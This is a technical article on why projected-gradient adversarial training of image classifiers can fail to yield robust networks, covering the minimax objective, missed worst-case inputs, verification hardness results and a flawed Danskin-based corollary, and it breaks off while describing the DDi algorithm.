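# Why adversarial training with projected gradient attacks can fail to produce robust networks

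## The minimax problem and how projected gradient training approximates it

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network, more resistant to small deliberate changes in its inputs. An algorithm searches for the change to each training example that hurts the network's performance most, and the network then trains on the changed example instead of the original. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of small steps, each meant to raise the network's loss. Networks trained this way often withstand attacks far better than ordinary ones. But the method doesn't guarantee robustness, because it only approximates the problem it is meant to solve, and the approximation can fail in several ways.

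### Adversarial examples and ordinary training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for similar images that it would misclassify. They found one for every image and every network they tried, and a human could hardly tell it from the original. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

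*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced much of this to the number of inputs. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by εmn. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel add up to a large change in the output.

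Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Write θ for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

the smallest average loss over examples from the data distribution D. The neighbours of x appear nowhere in this average. For that reason the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, argue that nobody should find the vulnerability surprising: the optimiser delivers what the objective asks for, and the objective does not mention an adversary.

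### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary into the objective. They first fix a perturbation set S, the changes δ that the adversary may add to an input. In their main experiments S holds every change of at most ε per coordinate, so that each pixel can become at most ε lighter or darker. The allowed inputs around a data point then fill a square if the input has two coordinates and a cube if it has three; "perturbation box" will do for any number. The training problem becomes

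$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each example, the inner maximisation holds θ fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. A change that attains the true maximum is a maximiser, and there may be several. The robust loss, ρ(θ), is the average of the maximum loss over examples, and the outer minimisation searches for parameters that make it small. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the adversary moves second because the maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary knows θ and can tailor the change to it.

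Choosing by the worst case is much older than neural networks. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, applied the idea to statistical procedures, and robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under uncertain data, developed from the same idea. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, summarises the rule as "assume the worst" and gives an example in which three options have worst payoffs of 4, 1 and 3 across five scenarios. The rule selects the first option, even though the third has a higher payoff in three of the five scenarios. Similarly, an adversarially robust classifier may give up some performance on typical inputs for a better worst case.

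Two groups had already brought this form to neural networks. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, minimised the sum of worst-case losses over an "uncertainty set" around each training point. They considered the exact inner maximum intractable in general and took a single step towards it instead. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote down nearly the same objective and observed that it equals the error rate under attack if L counts mistakes. A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so in practice people train on a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues added a stronger, multi-step search and claimed that it solves the problem well enough in practice, partly because restarting it from many random points gave similar losses each time.

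A small robust loss would protect even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because if the loss is small at the worst allowed perturbation, it is small at all of them. With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so the network predicts it. If the maximum loss over a perturbation box is below log 2, the network therefore classifies every point in the box correctly. Suppose that the robust loss, averaged over the data, is 0.01. Losses are never negative, so at most 0.01/0.69 of the inputs, about 1.4%, can have a worst-case loss of log 2 or more. The network classifies the rest correctly under every allowed attack.

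This argument needs the true maximum. If an attack ends at a loss of 0.01, the maximum is at least 0.01 but could be much higher, so the result guarantees no protection. Much of the trouble with adversarial training comes from this gap between the loss an attack finds and the true maximum.

### Points and boxes

Even with a perfect attack, classification is harder in adversarial training than in standard training. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points. When they draw a square of allowed perturbations around each point, the line cuts through some of the squares, and the corners on the wrong side are adversarial examples. The boundary must curve to avoid all the squares.

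Three points are enough for a worked version. Put class A at (0, 0) and (2, 0), put class B at (1, 0.5), and let ε = 0.3. A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the points. No straight line separates the boxes. Any line with both A boxes on one side also has the whole strip between them on that side, and this strip reaches up to height 0.3. The B box starts at height 0.2, so it dips into the strip. The boxes themselves do not touch, so a robust classifier does exist. One example is a V-shaped boundary with its tip at (1, −0.25) and arms that rise at 45 degrees. A small network can compute it with the score

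$$s(x_1,x_2)=x_2+0.25-\max(0,\,x_1-1)-\max(0,\,1-x_1),$$

where a positive score means class B. The two "max" terms are ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks: each passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A linear classifier has no such units and cannot draw the V. The same reasoning led Mądry and colleagues to expect that robust classification needs larger networks than ordinary classification does.

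### From one step to projected gradient descent

Practical attacks follow the gradient because brute force cannot solve the inner problem for an image. The perturbation box around a 28 × 28 image of a digit has 784 dimensions and about 10²³⁶ corners.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-size step. It treats the loss near x as a flat slope. On a flat slope the best move in each coordinate is the whole allowance ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

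$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this step is exactly right. With labels y = ±1, weights w and offset b, the adversary can lower the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁ and no more, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss then has a closed form:

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big).$$

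Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%.

In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place inside the box, so one long step can land at a point where the loss is not especially high. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM was designed for speed, not to produce the best possible attack. The natural fix is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the "basic iterative method". At each step they changed each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and they chose the number of steps so that the attack could reach the edge of the box. For ε = 8, their rule gives 10 steps.

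The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues is the same procedure from a random starting point in the box. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the nearest allowed point. For a box, projection amounts to clipping each coordinate. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.3, its value may range from 0.20 to 0.80. A step that takes it to 0.805 ends at 0.80 after clipping. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" in the name is correct if one thinks of it as going down the negative of the loss.)

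### The training loop

PGD adversarial training puts this attack inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of examples (x, y) from the training data.
2. Move each input to a random point in its perturbation box.
3. With θ fixed, take k gradient sign steps of size α on each input, and clip back into the box after every step.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered inputs, and treat those inputs as constants.
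5. Move θ a small step against this gradient.
6. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

Step 4 uses the attack's output as if it were a maximiser. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum, supports this under conditions that neural networks and approximate attacks do not fully meet.

Mądry and colleagues ran the loop on two standard image collections. For MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, they set ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and took 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, they set ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and took 7 steps of 2. These steps can move each pixel by up to 0.4 for MNIST and 14 for CIFAR-10. That is enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge, but an attack that starts near one side cannot reach the other, because the full width is 0.6 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

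More attack steps would make training slower. Shaham and colleagues estimated that even one step doubles the computation, since every update needs a second pass through the network. By the same count, 7 steps multiply it by about 8 and 40 steps by about 41. Mądry and colleagues also used only one random start per input, because the next pass over the data supplies a new one. The start is random because, according to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, training with a fixed start can flatten the loss at that point but leave it steep nearby, so the attack fails even though the network is no more robust.

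Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random changes, rather than searching for harmful ones, gave little protection against FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult example.

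### Why neither half of the problem is convex

A function is convex, like a bowl, if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave, like a dome, if the segment never runs above it. A local minimum is a point at least as low as everything near it, and a global minimum is at least as low as everything anywhere. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so a method that moves downhill with suitable steps will not end up at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Similarly, moving uphill on a concave function with suitable steps will not end at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

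A minimax problem is therefore manageable if the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ. Logistic regression is nearly as easy. Its robust loss is convex in the weights, and although its inner problem is not concave, the sign step still finds the maximum because the loss depends on δ only through a single linear expression. With neural networks, the robust loss is generally not convex in the weights and the sign step is not guaranteed to find the maximum, as the three-point example shows.

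In the inner problem for the B point at (1, 0.5), the loss grows as the score s falls, and s falls when x₁ moves away from 1 in either direction. Over the box, the loss therefore has two peaks, at the lower left and lower right corners, with lower loss between them, rather than the single peak of a dome. In the symmetric V, the peaks are equally high and s is 0.15 at both, so B is safe. Doubling the weight on max(0, x₁ − 1) makes the right arm of the V twice as steep. The score at the lower right corner then drops to −0.15, and that corner becomes an adversarial example. A PGD attack that starts in the left half of the box still climbs to the lower left corner, where the network is correct, and stops there.

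The outer problem is nonconvex for a different reason. Swapping the two ReLU units in the V network, so that each takes the other's weight and offset, leaves the network's function unchanged, so its robust cross-entropy loss on the three points is 0.62 either way. Halfway between these two parameter settings, both units have zero weight and offset. The V becomes a horizontal line at height −0.25, both A points are misclassified, and the robust loss is 0.83. A convex function can never be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Any network with interchangeable hidden units has this symmetry, so the difficulty does not depend on the particular numbers here.

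Gradient methods may still work despite non-convexity. Ordinary training of neural networks is also non-convex, and it usually works. But non-convexity removes the general guarantee of success, so we need more specific theorems and measurements to tell whether these methods succeed.

### Four ways to fail

People who write that adversarial training "fails to converge to a robust solution" may have any of four things in mind.

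*Non-convergence* means that the parameters never settle. The attack changes whenever the network does, so each can keep changing in response to the other. For example, in a model with one parameter θ and loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1, the inner maximum is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. Each update moves θ towards zero by a fixed amount, so once θ is close, it overshoots and usually oscillates around zero indefinitely. In this case, gradually decreasing the step size during training makes θ converge.

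*Suboptimal convergence* means the parameters settle at a point where the robust loss is higher than it needs to be. Suppose both ReLU units in the V network output zero throughout the three boxes. No gradient passes through them, so training can adjust only the linear part of the score. It will settle on a good straight line, although the V would give a lower robust loss.

*False robustness* means that the loss is low under the training attack but high under the true worst case. The lopsided V is an example if the attack always starts on the left. In an extreme case, a wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. PGD can also miss the worst input, so robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still gets right under a given attack, is only an upper bound on accuracy under the true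 worst case.

A *robust generalisation gap* means that the robust loss is low on the training data but high on new data. The objective averages over the whole distribution D, which nobody can access, so training uses an average over n examples instead. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, writes the two averages as approximately equal. Even a perfect attack and a perfect optimiser would not close the gap, because both use only the training examples.

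Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily during training, and took this as a sign that they were solving the original problem. The falling loss is evidence that training converges, but it doesn't rule out a better solution elsewhere, worse inputs that PGD never found, or poor results on new images. Their tests on held-out images, using longer attacks and other kinds of attack, help check for the last two problems, but only to the extent that those attacks come close to the true maximum of the loss.

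## Theory of the inner problem: when gradient ascent misses the worst input

In the lopsided V network, a PGD attack that started on the left stopped at a harmless corner and never found the adversarial example on the right. The attack was working correctly, but gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the maximum of a non-concave loss.

### What projected gradient ascent guarantees

Projected gradient ascent does guarantee a stationary point, where another gradient step, followed by projection, would change nothing. Either the gradient is zero there, or it points out of the box and the projection cancels the step. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) includes a short proof. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr, for some constant L, and that the attack steps by 1/L times the gradient.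 Then a step of length s raises the loss by at least Ls²/2. If the loss can rise by at most R in total, the steps cannot all be long. Within 2LR/τ² steps, at least one has length τ/L or less, and the attack is then nearly stationary, with a tolerance of τ.

With L = 10, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 or 40. The bound is a worst case, but short attacks also stop too early in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The number of steps it took to reach its best loss varied from image to image, and the default limit in AutoAttack, a popular attack package, usually ended the search too soon.

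The theorem doesn't strictly cover the usual PGD attack. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on, so it has no Lipschitz constant L. PGD also follows the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself.

A stationary point need not be even a local maximum. It can lie on a flat stretch or at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Projected gradient methods can reach a saddle even from a random start. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2018) describes a problem with linear constraints in which projected gradient descent converges to a saddle from any point in a small square, and a random start has a positive chance of landing in that square. Wang and colleagues later used closeness to stationarity to measure how well an attack has converged, but no such measure can distinguish a low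 local maximum from the global maximum.

### A worked example

Let the perturbation be a single number δ between −1 and 1, and let a network with two ReLU units produce the loss

$$\ell(\delta)=0.5\,\max(0,\delta)+2\,\max(0,-\delta-0.5).$$

In this example, the classifier makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 0.75. The first unit is active to the right of 0, the second is active to the left of −0.5, and the loss is flat at zero between those points. An attack that starts at a uniformly random point and takes small steps has three possible outcomes.

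| Start | Share of starts | End | Loss at the end | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 25% | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| −0.5 to 0 | 25% | Where it started | 0 | No |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | No |

All these end points are stationary, but only δ = −1 is the maximiser. Longer steps would not help, because the gradient is zero on the flat part and points away from the maximiser on the right half. The gradient is still useful. Errors occur only between −1 and −0.875, so a random guess would find one 6.25% of the time, while the attack finds one 25% of the time.

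One run misses the maximum with probability 0.75, so k independent restarts all miss it with probability 0.75ᵏ. This probability is 24% for five restarts and 5.6% for ten, and it takes 17 to get below 1%. If every input in a test set has this loss, the true robust accuracy is zero, but someone who attacks each input once will measure about 75%, and someone who uses ten restarts will measure about 6%.

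In this example, repeated runs reach different losses, which is at least a sign that some of them missed the maximum. With many coordinates, the runs can all reach nearly the same loss and still miss it. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates. If the loss is the average of ℓ(δᵢ) over them, each coordinate moves independently, so in each run about half end at 1, a quarter stay on the flat part and a quarter reach −1. The final loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.013 between runs. The maximum loss is 1, and the chance that a run gets past the error threshold of 0.75 is below 10⁻⁴².

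Mądry and colleagues offered the similar losses from different restarts as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well. The example shows that this evidence is weak, because restarts can all reach nearly the same loss when that loss is half the true maximum. The example is artificial, and a trained network need not resemble it. It is also easy for other algorithms, since optimizing each coordinate separately finds the maximum at once.

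### Why a better algorithm cannot always help

No algorithm can efficiently find the worst input for every network, unless P = NP. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying a network means proving that its outputs stay in an allowed range for every input in some region, or finding an input for which they don't. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and no known algorithm solves every instance of them in time polynomial in the instance's size. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that can reach a certain output only if some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is hard even with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022)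 filled a gap in an earlier proof and showed that the problem is also hard for networks with only ReLU activations.

A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the connection to attacks easy to see. Take any graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. Give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network output

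$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{lines }ij}|x_i-x_j|,$$

which takes two ReLU units per line. If all inputs but one are fixed, g is convex in the remaining one, so moving that input to 0 or to 1 never has to lower g. Some corner of the box is therefore a maximiser. A corner splits the points into a group at 0 and a group at 1, and g counts the lines between the groups. Finding the split with the most such lines is the "max-cut" problem, which is NP-hard. The box is an ordinary perturbation box around the point with every coordinate at 0.5, with a limit of 0.5 per coordinate. If g is the loss, an attack that always found the worst input would solve max-cut.

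Gradient ascent can miss the maximum even with four points in a chain. If it starts with x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < x₄, the two middle inputs have zero gradient, because moving either one lengthens one gap and shortens the next by the same amount. The outer inputs move to 0 and 1, and the attack stops at a value of 1. The maximum is 3, reached when the inputs alternate between 0 and 1.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the smallest change that fools a network, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. A certified lower bound on this size guarantees that no change smaller than the bound fools the network. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give a bound within a factor of about ln n of the true size, where n is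 the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof shows that such an algorithm would also approximate "set cover", the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, better than is possible in polynomial time.

That theorem is about the size of the smallest harmful change. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the maximum itself, proving that it is NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor. The hard part is telling a maximum of zero from a positive one, which any multiplicative approximation would have to do but an attack with a small absolute error might not. Soltanalian's main construction, however, has a wider gap. It turns formulas with m clauses into networks whose maximum is either m/3 or at most 0.3m.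 Telling these cases apart is still NP-hard, so guaranteeing a result within 5% of the maximum is NP-hard too.

The problem is easier when the input has few dimensions. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, so one can find the maximum in each region and keep the largest. A network with one hidden layer of n units and d input dimensions has at most on the order of nᵈ regions, which for 100 units is roughly 10⁴ with two dimensions but 10²⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues show that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

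### Hardness when both sides move

All these results are for a fixed network. Daskalakis and colleagues studied the case where a minimiser and a maximiser both move. They considered the problem of finding an approximate local min-max point, from which neither player can gain much with a short move. Such points always exist if the moves are short enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though the only obvious way to find it may be to follow an exponentially long path. They also proved, without any unproven assumption, that an algorithm that can only query the function's values and gradients can need a number of queries exponential in the dimension, whereas finding an approximate local minimum takes only polynomially many.

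The difference arises because the path can loop when two players oppose each other, as in the earlier example with loss θδ, where θ kept overshooting zero. When a single player minimises, the loss keeps falling, so the path never returns to an earlier point.

The 2020 proof used constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas in adversarial training the perturbation box does not depend on the network's parameters. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player moves freely within a separate hypercube. Even this version differs from adversarial training, which doesn't need a point that is optimal for both players. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of loss (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1, where x minimises and y maximises. No pair is optimal for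 both, because whenever x and y differ, moving x closer to y lowers the loss, and when they are equal, moving y away raises it. Yet the robust loss has a minimum of 0.25, at x = 0.5. The PPAD results therefore apply most directly to methods that update both players together until neither moves, and less directly to minimising the robust loss.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness theorem means that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but training may not produce those networks. Katz and colleagues made this point about their own result, and verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Their solver could ignore many of the units, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed certified bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact answer,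 more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method, although their own theorem rules out a guarantee of that kind for all networks.

Soltanalian shows that exact verification can stay hard even when a little noise disturbs finely tuned weights. In his model, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight and bias. No algorithm can verify the resulting networks exactly in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The gap between the two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, but the noise is small enough that it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not claim typical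 trained networks are hard.

PGD could therefore still reach the maximiser for most inputs to most trained networks, although it doesn't guarantee this. Only comparisons with exact solvers can show how often PGD succeeds, and such comparisons exist for small networks.

### Conditions under which ascent succeeds

Some theorems give positive results by assuming a friendlier loss. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For the inner problem it requires

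$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla \ell(\delta)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(\ell_{\max}-\ell(\delta))$$

for some μ > 0, so the gradient can vanish only at a global maximum. Ascent then solves the inner problem quickly, even if the loss is not concave. The flat part of the worked example violates the condition for every μ, since the gradient there is zero and the loss is 1 below its maximum. Their theorem also assumes an adversary with no constraints, which excludes the perturbation box.

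In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) kept the constraint and analysed an actual network. It has one hidden layer of m units and uses softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. The loss is squared error, and the weights are random, as at the start of training. The perturbation must lie in a small ball, which limits its Euclidean length rather than each coordinate, and the analysis assumes that the prediction error stays away from zero throughout the ball. If m is at least of order d^(5/2) for d inputs, and the radius and the step size η are small enough, then with high probability projected ascent gets close to a local maximum within order 1/η² steps. The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the attack reaches the surface, and that it does not get stuck at a saddle there.

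These assumptions are demanding. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units if the unknown constant is 1. The theorem also describes a network before training, but the attack matters most once the network has adapted to it.

More importantly, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum. In the worked example, δ = 1 is also a local maximum, and an attack that ends there misses the error. To argue that a local maximum is good enough, Deng and colleagues cite the observation of Mądry and colleagues that local maxima have similar losses. They add some theoretical support by showing that smaller inputs make the local maxima of their random network cluster more tightly. But the 784-coordinate example shows that the maxima an attack reaches can all have similar losses even when there is a much higher maximum that it almost never reaches.

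### How a missed maximum misdirects training

The attack's output also determines the next parameter update, so an error in the inner problem can spread to the outer one. Danskin's theorem obtains the gradient of the robust loss from a true maximiser. Liang and colleagues show what can happen when training uses a different stationary point. Their network is a single ReLU unit with weight θ, trained on one example with input 0 and label 0. With squared loss and perturbed inputs x between −1 and 1, the problem is

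$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le x\le 1}\ \max(0,\theta x)^2.$$

At θ = 1 the maximiser is x = 1, with a loss of 1. The gradient with respect to θ there is 2, so training on it would correctly reduce θ towards zero. But x = 0 is also a stationary point, and the gradient with respect to θ there is zero. An attack that starts from the unperturbed input, x = 0, never moves, so training stops at a robust loss of 1 even though zero was possible.

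In that example a failed attack merely wastes an update. It can also do harm. Give the two-unit network from the worked example one trainable parameter t, which shifts weight from one unit to the other:

$$\ell(t,\delta)=(0.5-t)\max(0,\delta)+(2+2t)\max(0,-\delta-0.5).$$

At t = 0 this is the original loss. The right peak has height 0.5 − t and the left peak has height 1 + t, so the best choice is t = −0.25, where both are 0.75 and the classifier makes no errors. Training should therefore lower t. But half of the attacks end at the right peak, where raising t reduces the loss, and only a quarter end at the left peak, where lowering t reduces it by the same amount, so on average the updates raise t.

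This continues until t is about 0.5. Over that time, the average loss under the training attack falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the training log shows steady improvement even though the true robust loss rises from 1 to 1.5.

Restarts can fix this even if the attack remains unreliable. Suppose each update uses the highest loss from several runs. With two runs, at least one reaches the left peak 44% of the time, but the highest loss found is still at the right peak 50% of the time, so t continues to rise. With three runs, these figures are 58% and 41%, and t falls towards the robust solution at −0.25. At the start of training, the three-run attack still misses the true maximum on 42% of updates.

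## Theory of the outer step: whether training on a worst-case input lowers the robust loss

In the last example, training moved the parameters in the wrong direction because the attack kept missing the maximum. A perfect attack would not guarantee a fix, because a gradient step taken at a true maximiser can still fail to lower the robust loss. This contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. For a smooth loss, the corollary fails only at exceptional parameter values, but training tends to move towards those values.

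### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The robust loss on this example is

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta).$$

A change in θ affects φ in two ways. The loss at the current worst input changes, and a different input may become the worst. Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in the 1960s, accounts for both. It requires S to be compact (closed and bounded, like a perturbation box), g to be differentiable in θ for every δ, and the gradient to vary continuously with θ and δ together. It doesn't require the loss to be convex in θ or concave in δ. Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

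$$\phi'(\theta,h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all maximisers at θ. The slope is one-sided: it is the limit of (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t as t shrinks to zero from above.

The formula follows from two bounds. When θ moves, every old maximiser is still an allowed perturbation, so φ must rise at least as fast as the loss at each of them. It cannot rise faster than the fastest-rising of these losses, because after a tiny move the new maximisers lie close to old ones, and the loss has nearly the same gradient in θ at both.

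If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that input. The training loop can therefore treat the attacked input as a constant, and if the gradient is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the robust loss. In the earlier example, the loss is θδ and the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0.5 the only maximiser is δ = 1, the gradient there is 1, and a small decrease in θ lowers |θ|.

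### The corollary and the gap in its proof

Corollary A.2 of Mądry and colleagues has no uniqueness condition. It states that minus the gradient at any maximiser δ̄ is a descent direction for φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let h be the gradient ∇L(θ, x + δ̄, y) with respect to θ.
2. By Danskin's theorem, φ′(θ, h) is the largest value of h·∇L over all maximisers.
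3. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, this value is at least h·h = ‖h‖².
4. If h is not zero, the slope is therefore positive.
5. "Therefore it gives a descent direction."

Everything up to step 4 is correct. But a positive slope along h only means that the robust loss rises when θ moves along plus h, whereas the corollary concerns minus h. For a differentiable function, the slope along −h is minus the slope along h, so step 5 would follow. A maximum of several functions can have a kink, though, and at a kink it can rise both ways, as |θ| does at zero. The slope that the corollary needs is

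$$\phi'(\theta,-h)=-\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

This is negative only if h·∇g is positive at every maximiser, meaning that the gradient at each one points less than 90 degrees away from h. A unique maximiser with a nonzero gradient always meets this condition. If there are several maximisers, some may not meet it.

The same argument does work when the inner problem is a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for a loss minimised over both inputs and parameters. Danskin's formula then contains a minimum, so the slope along −h is at most −‖h‖², which proves descent. The argument needs a minimum because lowering any one of several equally low points lowers the minimum, whereas a maximum falls only if all the equally high peaks come down.

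Danskin's theorem became a common justification for adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the maximiser, without requiring the maximiser to be unique. It acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack solves the inner problem only approximately, but appeals to good results in practice.

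### Two counterexamples

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Cevher, a co-author, gives the loss θδ as a counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the corollary implies that decreasing θ lowers the robust loss. But decreasing θ by any η > 0 raises the robust loss from 0 to η, so a smaller learning rate does not help.

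This is enough to refute the corollary, but it is not much of a problem for training. The robust loss |θ| is already at its minimum, so no step could have lowered it. A more serious failure needs a point from which descent is possible. Let the model have two parameters, let the adversary choose between δ = 1 and δ = −1, and let the loss be

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \phi(\theta)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|.$$

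Adding a constant would keep the loss positive near the origin without changing any gradient. At the origin, both choices of δ maximise the loss, and the corresponding gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The table gives the losses after three possible steps from there.

| Step | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −η(1, 2) | −5η | 3η | 3η |
| −η(1, −2) | 3η | −5η | 3η |
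| −η(1, 0) | −η | −η | −η |

Training on either maximiser lowers the loss at that point by 5η but raises it by 3η at the other, which becomes the new worst case. The step along (−1, 0) lowers the loss at both maximisers, though by less than 5η, so the robust loss falls.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

To find steps of this kind, Latorre and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe it in a form that amounts to four steps:

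1. For each input in the batch, collect M adversarial examples that serve as approximate maximisers, for instance by running a PGD attack from M starting points.
2. For each m from 1 to M, compute the gradient gₘ of the batch's average loss, using the m-th adversarial example of every input.
3. Find non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. Call this shortest average v.
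4. Scale v to length 1 and move θ against it.

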